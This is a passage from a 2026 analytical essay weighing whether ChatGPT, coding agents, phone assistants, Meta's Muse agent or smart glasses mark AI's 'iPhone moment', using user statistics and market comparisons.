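| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion users, compared with 103 for Facebook. OpenAI had hoped to get there sooner, by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Growth may have slowed since September, when the figure was 1.2 billion. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that Adam Fry of OpenAI gave the same figure on 2 November. The company was still using it in December, although rounding could hide tens of millions of new users.

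The count of ChatGPT users is probably somewhat too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI admits in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. But The News in Data cites an estimate of about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 from the research firm Sensor Tower, which measures all apps in the same way. Duplicates are therefore unlikely to change the conclusion that ChatGPT has clearly reached mass adoption. It also now has more than 100 million paying subscribers, counting business seats, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

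ChatGPT is less like the iPhone in how it has changed people's habits. Most people seem to have added it to their old routine, whereas people who bought an iPhone usually stopped using their old phone. Graphite's *Five Percent*, an analysis by a marketing firm, finds no sign of the drop in searching that should have followed if people had moved to chatting instead. Searches on search engines and chatbots together grew 26% worldwide in 2025, and Google's traffic did not fall. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in October 2026 that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

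Search counts may not show part of the change, though. Pichai credited Google's investment in AI for the growth, and Google now answers many searches with AI-generated text. Someone who types a long question into Google and reads the AI's answer has changed their habits while still using Google Search.

Whether ChatGPT passes the platform test depends on what counts as building on it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 4 million developers had built with its technology. Fortune (2025) played down the figure, noting that Supabase, a far less famous startup, had the same number. Most of OpenAI's developers use its models through the API and sell the results on their own websites or in phone apps, so they can switch to another company's model fairly easily. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute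 by October 2026. OpenAI had reported 6 billion a year earlier.

Apps inside ChatGPT are closer to Apple's 2008 App Store, because their developers depend on OpenAI to reach customers. At launch, VentureBeat said the apps turned the chatbot into "effectively an operating system". An operating system needs at least a few programs that people choose it for, as many people chose a smartphone for its maps or messaging. A year after launch, no app inside ChatGPT has become famous as a reason to choose ChatGPT.

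Huang was therefore right about the public discovery and partly right about the platform. ChatGPT falls short of Altman's definition, and his judgment carries some weight because he runs the company that makes it. But he also has new agents and devices to sell, which gives him a reason to say the big change is still coming.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are the strongest evidence that AI has changed how people use computers. A programmer who once typed every line can now describe a feature, let the agent write it and spend the time reviewing the result. The developers Demirer and colleagues followed chose to adopt these tools, and their gains in activity lasted.

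Relatively few people use coding agents. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, ITdaily reports, or about one for every 560 people using ChatGPT. Its user count had more than tripled since the start of the year and must have grown a great deal since then, and it leaves out rival agents such as Claude Code. But the world has only tens of millions of professional programmers, so coding agents can reach a mass public only if other people start using them, to make software or for other work.

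Coding agents may be AI's BlackBerry. BlackBerrys had devoted owners and changed how office workers dealt with email years before the iPhone. They showed that people wanted the internet in their pockets, but the product that reached everyone else had no physical keyboard. Coding agents may show that people will delegate long jobs without showing what the product for everyone else will look like. Programmers can test an agent's work, and they are more used to describing exactly what they want than most people arranging a dinner are.

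The comparison may be too pessimistic, because software is easier to adapt than a phone's physical keyboard. OpenAI has already put Codex into ChatGPT and extended it to office work. If accountants and teachers adopt it as programmers did, people may later date AI's iPhone moment to the first good coding agents.

### Whether the phone will absorb AI

AI may instead become part of the phone. According to Graphite, 83% of AI use worldwide already happens in mobile apps. Apple said in January 2026 that more than 2.5 billion of its devices were in active use, and Google said in 2021 that there were over 3 billion Android devices. Either company can use one software update to put an assistant in front of more people than OpenAI has reached in four years.

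The iPhone needed new hardware because no software update could make a Treo's screen detect two fingers at once. An agent needs a microphone, a screen and a fast connection, which every modern phone has. It also needs permission to read messages and operate apps, which Apple and Google can grant to their own assistants. If the person arranging the dinner held down a button and asked for a free evening, Apple's or Google's built-in assistant could look through the messages in which the friends discussed dates, check the calendar and show three restaurants on the screen.

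Google is further along than Apple. Its Gemini assistant has been replacing the older Google Assistant on Android, and in February 2026 Google began testing a version that can order food or a taxi by operating the apps on some of the newest phones. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier. Sensor Tower's estimates are lower than Google's, at 662 million in May, when Google claimed 900 million. Rijo reports that Google will bring agents to its search engine next. Google also has much of the context an agent needs. *OpenAI vs. Apple?* (Shontell, 2025) lists Android, YouTube, Maps, Gmail and people's search histories as the largest store of personal data any AI company has.

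Apple has the access but has struggled to build the assistant. In June 2024 it demonstrated a version of Siri that could find a relative's flight in an old email and act inside other apps. It postponed that version in March 2025. Its January 2026 deal with Google was meant to help it deliver a more personal Siri later in the year. Altman still regards Apple, not Google, as his most dangerous long-term rival, according to Shontell. That makes sense if he thinks models will become easy to buy while few companies will control the device.

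But owning the interface did not save Palm, Nokia or Microsoft, and today's owners have their own reasons to hesitate. Search and related advertising brought Alphabet, Google's parent company, $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, half of its revenue. An agent that picks a restaurant and books it leaves its owner no results page to show ads on. Google can look for other ways to charge, but it has more to lose from a complete change than OpenAI does.

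People also do not always use the chatbot that comes with their phone. Apptopia, a data firm, estimated that ChatGPT had 45.3% of the chatbot app market in January 2026 and Gemini had 25.2%, although Google could promote Gemini on billions of Android phones (Fortune, 2026). A year earlier the shares were 69.1% and 14.7%. The trend favours Google, but ChatGPT's lead shows that a separate app can beat a built-in one when people like it better.

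### Muse and smart glasses

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, hopes to bring about the change with Muse, a personal agent it launched on 8 September 2026, three weeks before Dots. Muse is free and can fill in forms, book tables and pay bills once people connect it to their email, bank and other accounts. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) describes Muse as an easier version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had attracted enthusiasts earlier in the year.

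More than 500,000 people used Muse in its first week. It topped the app stores in September, and Parekh called it the surprise hit of the month. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is about one person in 40. The first iPhone sold fewer than 10 million units in its first year, but it cost hundreds of dollars, while a Muse account is free.

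Opening an account is also weak evidence that someone's habits have changed. Meta's social network Threads signed up 100 million people in five days in 2023, and daily use fell by more than half within weeks. Muse requires more trust than Threads did because people give it access to their accounts, so those who finish setting it up may be more serious about using it. It is unknown how many of them still sort their own email. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, so he has a strong reason to promote it.

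Most people use Muse on their phones, so it could succeed without any new device. But Meta would then depend on Apple and Google, as OpenAI does. Zuckerberg's proposed solution is smart glasses. He argued in his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence* that glasses would become people's main computing devices because they can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. A phone in a pocket cannot do that, and people don't have to take glasses out to use them.

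The glasses are selling, though mostly as accessories. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, said it sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, after about 2 million in the previous two years combined. Meta's newest ordinary model starts at $449, and an audio version without a camera costs $349 (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*). People use the glasses to take photographs, listen to music and ask questions. The glasses connect to the owner's phone and are far from replacing it. In September, Meta was still working to bring Muse to them. Parekh considers smart glasses a "Science Project" for now.

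Two of Meta's other devices test the idea more directly. The Muse Charm, due in December, is a palm-sized gadget with a screen that lets its owner talk to the agent without a phone. It will have to give people a better reason to carry it than the Rabbit r1 did. Meta's VR glasses, due in spring 2027 at $1,300, let the wearer open an app by looking at it and moving a finger. This is direct manipulation, which is closer to multi-touch than any agent is. But the glasses need a cable to a separate unit that holds the battery and processor, which suggests that the parts are not ready. Zuckerberg admits that he wrongly expected virtual reality to reach a mass market before AI, and Meta has lost more than $85 billion on its devices division since 2021.

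### Many products at once

The iPhone may be the wrong comparison, because people can start using AI without choosing a new product. Epoch AI suggests that much of AI's future growth could come from products people already use, such as Google Search, which shows AI summaries above its results, instead of separate chatbots. By Meta's count, its assistant reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT took, because Meta put it inside apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram.

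AI use is also spreading across separate products. ChatGPT lost more than a third of its market share in a year while its audience kept growing, so rivals must have grown faster. Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app went from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. A programmer may now use Claude Code at work, Gemini for searches and Muse for restaurant bookings, and may date the change in their habits to a different month for each.

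One weakness of this view is that smartphones were also spreading through many products in 2006, and the iPhone still came along. Other companies then copied it, and within a few years nearly every new phone was built around a touchscreen. Personal agents show an early sign of the same convergence, since Muse and Dots both connect to a person's accounts and offer help unasked. If that design becomes standard, the credit may belong largely to OpenClaw, whose creator joined OpenAI in February 2026, even though most people would never have used it, just as few people ever used a FingerWorks pad.

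### What would count against each view

| View | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT was the iPhone moment | Within a few years, most of its users leave chat for a product that changes their day far more |
| Coding agents were the moment | Office workers get agents of the same quality and go on working as before |
| The phone will absorb AI | Siri and Gemini can run errands well, but people still open a separate assistant for them |
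| Muse will be the moment | Most of its 10 million accounts are idle by the spring |
| Smart glasses will be the moment | Sales keep rising, but owners use the glasses for music and photographs and their phones for everything else |
| There will be no single moment | Rivals all copy one product's interface within two or three years, as phone makers copied the iPhone |

Some of these outcomes could happen together. The phone could absorb AI gradually, with no single moment, or Apple could copy Muse so well that people remember Apple's version instead of Muse.

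Current user figures can't show which view is right, because they count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who lets an AI agent manage their email. It would be more useful to know which tasks people have stopped doing themselves. Businesses that deal with agents could measure this. For example, OpenTable, a booking service that works with Meta on Muse, could publish the share of its reservations that agents now make.
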